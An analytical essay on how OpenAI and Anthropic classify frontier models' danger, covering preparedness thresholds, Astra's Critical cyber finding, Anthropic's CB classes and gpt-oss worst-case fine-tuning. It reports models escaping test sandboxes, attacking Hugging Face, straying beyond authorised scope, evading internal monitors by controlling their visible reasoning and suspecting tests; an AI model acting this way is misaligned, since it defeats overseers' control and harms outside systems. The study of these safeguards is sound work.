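Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, and they run it at its highest settings with the best available tools. If anyone will be able to download the model's parameters, testers may also retrain it as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with its model gpt-oss. The company treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities because people may later find better ways to use it.

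The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the model's test results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower studies, such as expert attacks or laboratory trials. It then assesses a separate report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, with oversight from a board committee.

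Keeping the two reports separate avoids much of the circular reasoning in Boeing's case. The first version of the framework let OpenAI release a model if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, so a safeguard could lower the class that release depended on. Under the 2025 version, a High model remains High after safeguards are added, and those safeguards have to be good enough for that level.

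The automated tests are better at clearing a model than at convicting it. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, the company explains that some tests can help to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but that passing them does not prove it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being above a threshold before testing. All models above the threshold pass the tests, and so do 30% of those below it. If this model passes, the chance becomes:

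0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 27%

The model is still probably below the threshold, but OpenAI can no longer rule out that it is above. In the same document, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold in this situation, even without direct evidence. This precautionary classing is sensible when a missed danger would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards, but it can also lead to saturation. If 90% of the models below the threshold passed, a pass would raise the chance that a model is above it only from 10% to 11%, yet every model that passed would go into the higher class. OpenAI would then need the slower studies to tell which of those models were above the threshold.

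### The lower levels and persuasion

The first version of the framework had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI removed the lower two in 2025, saying they played no operational part in its work. That is a fair reason, since a medium rating triggered no extra safeguards. But the medium rating also gave outsiders an early sign that a model was approaching the High threshold. Now a model just below High has the same public status as one far below it.

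OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. It reasoned that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and mostly needed solutions across society. It said it would deal with them by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, setting rules for how its models behave, and investigating influence operations.

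A good argument for this is that the effect of a propaganda campaign depends on its accounts, audience and reach, which a test of the model alone does not measure. However, the success of a biological attack also depends on things outside the model, such as a laboratory, and OpenAI still tracks biology. A stolen election may also be a very grave harm that nobody can sensibly express as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI's floor would exclude it for that reason.

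OpenAI's 2026 document covers manipulation again because the EU's Code of Practice does. OpenAI lists it as a systemic risk but has not yet defined tiers for it, although it has three each for cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. The company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers to monitor for it after release.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards

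OpenAI may relax its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

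The reasoning is about marginal risk. If a would-be poisoner can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, refusing that help in ChatGPT prevents very little harm and still obstructs legitimate researchers. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is less capable, harder to obtain or likely to disappear from the market. A second source of help can also matter to an attacker who failed with the first.

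The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk constrains OpenAI more, but OpenAI itself assesses the risk.

The clause changes the safeguards but not the model's level, so a High model could remain High while the standard of evidence was lowered. Competitors can also affect the result without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges any set of safeguards. OpenAI has to announce an adjustment only when it uses the clause. Using it would mean measuring a model's danger against the tools of 2021 and its safeguards against the worst current competitor. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that it has used the clause.

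### ChatGPT agent: High in biology as a precaution

OpenAI first classed a model as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it chose to treat the model as High in biology and chemistry anyway. A month earlier, it had announced that its models were approaching the threshold and that it was strengthening its safeguards.

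OpenAI still released the system to paying subscribers, but the classification changed its protections. The company trained the system to refuse dangerous requests that might look like ordinary science, ran automated checks on biological content at all times, and had procedures for acting against accounts that tried to misuse it. OpenAI therefore prepared for the High level before it had proof that a model had reached it, which is the main advantage of classifying a model as a precaution.

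### GPT-5.3-Codex: the dispute over internal safeguards

In December 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that OpenAI was assuming its new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and running code, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. It again said that it lacked definitive proof that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

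Paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately. OpenAI delayed full access for developers who wanted to connect it to their own software, added monitoring for cyber misuse, and set up a programme to give vetted security professionals fewer restrictions.

Within days, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken its own framework. The framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models at the High level in cybersecurity, and the group alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. It argued that this also broke California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

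OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The framework's wording partly supports each side, but the simplest reading favours The Midas Project. In describing the cyber risk, OpenAI uses the words "in conjunction with" when it says that a model with long-range autonomy could get past the company's own controls. But the list of required safeguards beside that description does not make long-range autonomy a condition. In a separate table, OpenAI's planned response to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment report whenever a model is High or Critical in any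 tracked area.

OpenAI's interpretation also makes a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the company finds hard to test. Long-range autonomy is one of its research categories, which it sets aside partly because some of those categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out High cyber ability, but it took the lack of demonstrated autonomy as a reason to leave the safeguard out.

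There appears to have been no public ruling on the complaint. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* connects that case to events later than those in the complaint. That July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state's attorney general called this one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

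### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Internal tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in coding and cybersecurity, and expert assessments supported these results. OpenAI had judged every earlier model, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, to be below Critical.

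OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

By 1 September the company had moved from precaution to a finding. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it described three kinds of evidence:

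- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
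- In an assessment led by experts, Astra built a chain of attacks on a hardened browser. Opening a single web page was enough for the attack to escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer.
- Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could do what the Critical threshold describes, but OpenAI describes successful attacks on only one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and exploits of "all severity levels". The company may have had more results than it published. Either way, it erred towards the higher class rather than wait for an example of every kind.

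### What changed when OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, so those limits may have changed.

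The restrictions apply to what most customers can do with the model, and its class stays the same. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be:

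1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse a similar one. The calculation shows why OpenAI also needs its automated checks outside the model and its ability to act against suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also had to guard against Astra doing harm without a malicious user. It placed models in a simulated version of the kind of test that had led to the Hugging Face attack, with tempting routes to systems outside the assigned task. Sol, without its usual protections, tried to use those routes in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and stops activity that looks unauthorised.

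That second layer has a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade detection, and that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol overall. Still, the monitors are supposed to catch the model when its training fails, and they became less reliable while its cyber ability rose.

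OpenAI expects its checks to sometimes pause or stop legitimate work too, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

### Did OpenAI follow its rule for Critical models?

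The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra in August. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. After two weeks it resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted the large run on 28 August. On 18 August it said that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

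OpenAI can argue that this was enough, because the rule requires a halt only until the controls exist. It had listed stricter controls on 7 August, so work that met them could continue. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it also said that its safeguards had to cover both misuse and unauthorised action by the model.

But the blog post only lists controls, without a standard that an outsider could use to judge them. For High models, OpenAI at least has an appendix with examples of controls and ways to test them. It does not appear to have published an updated framework with an equivalent for Critical models by the time it released Astra. This broke no firm promise, because OpenAI had said only that it "expected" to update the framework first. But it wrote the standard for its most dangerous class while preparing to release a model in that class.

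The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap. OpenAI says that its normal production safeguards would have prevented the attack, which implies that they were not active during the test in which it began. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers need a version that rarely refuses, so testing a model to class it can be one of the riskier things a company does with it. Before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor every internal task in which models used tools. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing.

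### The rules at the end of 2026

The April 2025 framework still appears to be in force in December 2026. In August, OpenAI said it would revise it, and Axios noted that much of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers protections from research through to release, but no new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have accompanied it.

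OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has applied alongside its Preparedness Framework since May 2026. When publishing the newer document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. Its Tiers 2 and 3 for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the High and Critical wording. Tier 1 covers models below Tier 2, so it partly restores the lower levels that OpenAI had dropped.

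The newer document describes the required safeguards in less detail. In it, OpenAI promises measures "appropriate" to a model's capability and deployment, and does not repeat the list that The Midas Project relied on. Since OpenAI names this document as its framework under California's law, a similar complaint would now rest on less specific text.

OpenAI still sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides the class. The Dukakis Institute, an American policy institute, credits the company with disclosing unusually well, including facts against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI assessed "Critical" itself, on its own scale, so nobody outside can say whether the threshold matches another developer's. Outside testers have had some access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation.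 In November, OpenAI also signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

Accounts differ on who does the internal work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for each area, so the Safety Advisory Group becomes more important as the place where somebody sees all the results together.

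Critical is also the top of the scale, so later models with Astra's cyber ability will receive the same class however much more dangerous they are. OpenAI has already had to distinguish between such models by other means. It held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's capability thresholds do not measure this behaviour.

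## Anthropic's thresholds and one model released in two versions

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has also needed a way to distinguish between very capable models by their chemical and biological weapons risk. It now uses two classes, one for models that help people make known weapons and one for models that could replace the experts needed to invent new ones. Since June 2026 it has released the same model in two versions with different safeguards, which raises the question of whether a severity class applies to a model or to the way a company releases it.

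### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. An ASL is a set of precautions, and the capability threshold that triggers it serves as the severity class.

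Until May 2025, Anthropic released every Claude model under ASL-2. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. The weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's filters. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

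The policy put the burden of proof on the lower class. As Anthropic explains in *Activating ASL3 protections*, the higher standard applied if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Write c for the model's ability, T for the threshold and m for a safety margin. Anthropic could keep a model at the lower level only if it had established that:

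c < T − m

A model just below the threshold therefore got the same safeguards as one above it.

### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 at the same time.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of one of the tests, a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged about 25%, the Sonnet 4 group about 42% and the Opus 4 group about 63%, roughly 2.5 times the control group's score.

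The groups were too small to make that ratio precise. In a group of nine, one participant who scored 45 points higher would raise the average by five points. If the control group had averaged 30%, the ratio would have been 2.1. The trial also did not test whether anyone could do the laboratory work needed to turn a good plan into a working weapon.

Anthropic's *System card* for the two models describes other tests the company ran, including attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, long virology tasks, and a test of whether the model could get around the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Afterwards the company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out. To show that the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed evidence that people with basic training could build and use a weapon with the model's help, and nobody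 can ethically run that experiment. It needed much less evidence to show that a model was safely below the threshold, as it had done for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The new safeguards targeted long, step-by-step help with weapons and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block a small category of weapons-related content. It paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. It also adopted more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

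### What version 3 changed

Anthropic replaced this scheme on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, the ASLs appear only in an appendix of notes. The main text covers recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and Risk Reports, which assess all the company's models together and which outsiders may review. *Section 2*, a published summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the new policy as placing less emphasis on whether a model is above a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. The capability thresholds and the ASL-3 safeguards remain in use.

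Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate, which no longer applies if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by one careful company may do little good if a less careful rival continues, and OpenAI's framework has a similar clause about rivals. But the original policy gave each class a fixed consequence, because the company had to provide the safeguards or stop. Under version 3, a higher class may mainly require the company to give a longer argument in a Risk Report.

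Anthropic can still choose to slow down. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards and security. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The decision was voluntary, and a company under more commercial pressure could decide differently.

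Some outsiders, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the old process was failing before Anthropic replaced it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that ASL-3 was right for that model but thought the process behind the decision was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for later ones.

### Two classes for chemical and biological weapons

The two classes differ in who gets the help as well as in the kind of weapon.

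| Class | Who gets help | Kind of weapon | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People or groups with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Known chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage | Significant help to make or obtain the weapon and use it |
| CB-2 | A well-resourced team | New chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm | The model can replace the rare expert the team would otherwise have to recruit, from design to use |

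This split lets Anthropic formally distinguish a model that helps a science graduate from one that replaces a leading specialist. Anthropic has treated many of its recent models as CB-1, and its tests for that class no longer tell the best ones apart. On a virology test where experts averaged 0.221, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, Opus 4.7 scored 0.50 and Mythos Preview scored 0.57. Anthropic now places a stronger model in CB-1 unless it has compelling evidence to the contrary.

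CB-1 still has some use for less capable models. In its safety report for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the model to be of limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

But the two classes leave a gap. A model might make a skilled, well-funded team much more likely to succeed with a new weapon without replacing any of the team's experts. The model would be CB-1 because of what it can do for novices, and its help to the team would not affect its class. Mythos 5 turned out to be such a model.

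### Why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 out of CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, describes two versions of one new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and released Mythos 5 without them to a few vetted partners. It wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

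The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless task. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist scored higher than every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

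That result is limited evidence. If the specialists and generalists had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the first two of six places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). More importantly, no team worked without the model, so nobody measured the specialists' usual advantage. The exercise suggests that Mythos 5 narrows the gap, but it cannot show by how much.

Other tests supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than 90% of 57 skilled people who had attempted the same task. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it said it was the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

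Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold for two main reasons. First, the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new. When it went beyond the literature, users needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. Second, it had poor strategic judgement. It accepted whatever framing a user gave it, carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them, and missed how errors accumulate over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three people planned catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps.

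Anthropic also considered how these results might carry over to real work. AI systems often do better on well-defined tests than in practice, and getting the most out of Mythos 5 took expertise in both science and language models. On the other hand, the company could not test the model's designs in a laboratory. It expected better prompting and software to fix some of the model's weaknesses, such as invented citations.

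### The case for putting Mythos 5 in the higher class

Anthropic reversed the burden of proof between the two classes. It treated Opus 4 as above a threshold because it could not show that the model was far enough below it. But it described Mythos 5 as "near the border" of CB-2 and said the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. Such a model fails the condition c < T − m, so the old rule would have put it in the higher class. Version 3's emphasis on overall risk makes the different treatment easier to justify, but it also removes the presumption that protected against wishful thinking.

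The threshold's wording also mattered. Version 2.2, the last policy before 3.0, had a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams, including by speeding up work they already did. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. It would have been much harder to classify the model as below CBRN-4 than as below a threshold that requires it to replace a specialist.

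Anthropic has been adjusting the threshold as well. Version 3.3 of its policy, which it applied to Mythos 5, took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the system card. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. New evidence can be a good reason to revise a threshold, but outsiders can judge a revision better if the company also publishes the class the model would have had under the old wording.

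The stricter definition has a reasonable defence. Any good research assistant speeds up experts, so a class that counted acceleration would soon contain every capable model. Replacing a rare specialist is a more distinctive change, because the shortage of such people limits how many groups can attempt a new weapon. Anthropic also gave both versions more protection than CB-1 alone required. It put new classifiers on Fable 5 to restrict advanced biology and planned to give only vetted users access to those abilities through Mythos 5.

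That defence works better for public access than for theft. The actors who would benefit most from Mythos 5 are well resourced, and some of them are states. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security, which it designed mainly against non-state attackers. It acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of stealing the unsafeguarded model if it made a determined attempt, but did not think such states were prioritising this. The protection was therefore weakest against the actors who would benefit most from the model, and a CB-2 finding would have made that harder to accept.

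### The same judgement in September

Anthropic repeated much of the assessment for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. In the pair's *System Card* (2026), the company again treated the model as CB-1 and decided that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It found only modest gains over Mythos 5.

In this run of the rice exercise, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams. The order has changed since June, but with so few teams that means very little. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

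Anthropic also cited two weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 as reasons for placing it below CB-2. The model sometimes misrepresented earlier research findings, and it gave unhedged estimates and laboratory plans that ignored the limits users had set. Testers had mostly used an earlier version trained not to refuse, and Anthropic suspected that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the final model did, which it said modestly reduced its confidence. Such a bias would make the final model look further from the threshold than it is, so it weakens the case for the lower class.

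### One set of weights in two releases

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any difference in danger between them comes from the deployment context. If a user asks Fable for certain help with biology or cybersecurity, a classifier can block the request, and in Anthropic's own apps a weaker Opus model answers instead. Mythos has more permissive safeguards for vetted people and organisations. OpenAI limited access to Astra's cyber abilities in a similar way, but used the same model name for both kinds of access.

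Anthropic's CB classes apply to the model, so both versions have the same class. The third column below shows where each version might fall if an assessor classed them by deployment context instead.

| What the assessor classes | By capability | By deployment context | What could change the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | CB-1, close to CB-2 | No class, because weights in storage have no users | Theft |
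| Fable 5.1 | The same | Lower, because the public gets a weaker model's answers on blocked topics | Looser classifiers, or a way around them |
| Mythos 5.1 | The same | Higher per user, but with far fewer users | Wider access, or a partner who is dishonest or gets hacked |

Tests give some support for Fable's lower class. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers kept sending requests to Opus 4.8. Someone with access only to Fable would reasonably treat it as a weaker product. But the lower class depends on the classifiers, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult but not impossible to defeat in cybersecurity. If that class then reduced the evidence required for the classifiers, the credit would be circular, as it was with Boeing's pilots. Anthropic avoids this by assigning a class to the weights first and judging the safeguards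 separately.

The capability class alone is also not enough, because it is the same for a version open to everyone and one open only to a few vetted laboratories. Anthropic needs the capability class to decide how well to protect the model's weights, and an assessment of each release to decide who may use it.

### How the contexts have widened

A model's context can change without retraining. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85% in August. The company wanted fewer false alarms and still barred sensitive work such as virology and toxicology. The drop could mean that the classifiers have become more accurate or that they let more harmful requests through. To tell which, an assessor would also need to know what share of dangerous requests the classifiers still stop.

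Anthropic loosened the filters again in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before.

Access to Mythos has grown at the same time. In June only partners that defend critical software could use it. By November any organisation could apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and every business on the Claude Enterprise plan could use the model indirectly through Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in code. Scanning a company's own code is much more limited than open access, so risk has not necessarily grown as much as the audience. Still, Mythos 5 looked safe in June because only a small group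 could use it, which is no longer the case.

Expertise alone does not show that a user is safe. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Vetting therefore has to cover what users intend to do as well as whether they have a proper laboratory.

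Governments can also change a model's deployment context. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* records that Anthropic suspended access to both versions on 12 June, three days after the system card, following a US export-control directive. The suspension covered Fable despite its extra safeguards.

### When the assumed context is wrong

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August Risk Report that its classifiers against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors, where outsiders would have expected them to be on. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict. The contractors may all have been harmless, but a severity class based on the assumption that the classifiers were on would have been wrong for all those exchanges.

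In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that the evaluators had assumed were contained. In its August Risk Report the company raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

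A model's behaviour affects how far anyone can rely on its context. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), most of which were impossible to solve without leaving it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Opus 5.5, a September model from Anthropic's general-purpose line, in 3.3%. That is a large improvement, but the 5.2 models were also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were in a test, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

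### If somebody steals the weights

Someone who stole the model behind Fable and Mythos would get it without the classifiers, account checks and monitoring, which run on Anthropic's computers. The stolen model would still refuse some requests, but the thief could try to train those refusals away. At that point, only the capability class would describe the hazard.

A simple sum shows how much theft can matter. Let r₁ be the risk from the public release with its safeguards on, r₂ the risk if a hostile group has the weights, and t the chance that one obtains them. The total is roughly:

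R = r₁ + t × r₂

As an invented example, suppose r₂ is 100 times r₁. A 1% chance of theft would then add as much risk as the entire public release, and better classifiers would not reduce the risk from theft. The same calculation applies to Anthropic's less restricted models. With its safeguards disabled, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. For this kind of work, stolen Opus weights would be almost as useful as stolen Mythos weights.

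Anthropic gave security as one reason for delaying its next model. Mathur reports that the company has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and now keeps its most sensitive models on computing clusters that few people can access. The number of fixes shows that Anthropic is looking hard for flaws, but also that the systems protecting its earlier model weights contained them.

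## Judging gpt-oss by its worst plausible misuse

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to consider what anyone with a suitable computer could do with them, just as Anthropic has to consider what a thief could do with its models' weights. OpenAI published the weights of two text-only language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had to settle their severity class before release because it could not take the models back afterwards.

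### Why open weights leave only the model to class

A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten a filter or close an account. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall every copy or make sure every copy gets a safety update, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. Each person who downloads the model then decides its deployment context. OpenAI called its safety document for gpt-oss a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems that use it.

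Users can also remove the safeguards. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without making the model less capable. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, and OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that reduction. Neither safeguard was a good reason to assign a lower severity class.

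The severity class also has heavier consequences for an open model. OpenAI cannot maintain the safeguards it requires for a High model on other people's computers, so a High finding would probably have stopped the release of gpt-oss.

### What OpenAI tested

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, studied how dangerous somebody could make gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity by training it further. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from High in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

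The researchers imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. This adversary could substantially retrain gpt-oss but could not build a model of that quality from scratch. To simulate this adversary, the researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it on tasks in each area while it used a web browser or a computer terminal. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match, and did not release the resulting models.

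OpenAI's researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the gpt-oss models with human experts on four biology tests.

| Test | Expert score | All the models, including retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
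| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above it |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) | Above it |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below it |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below it |

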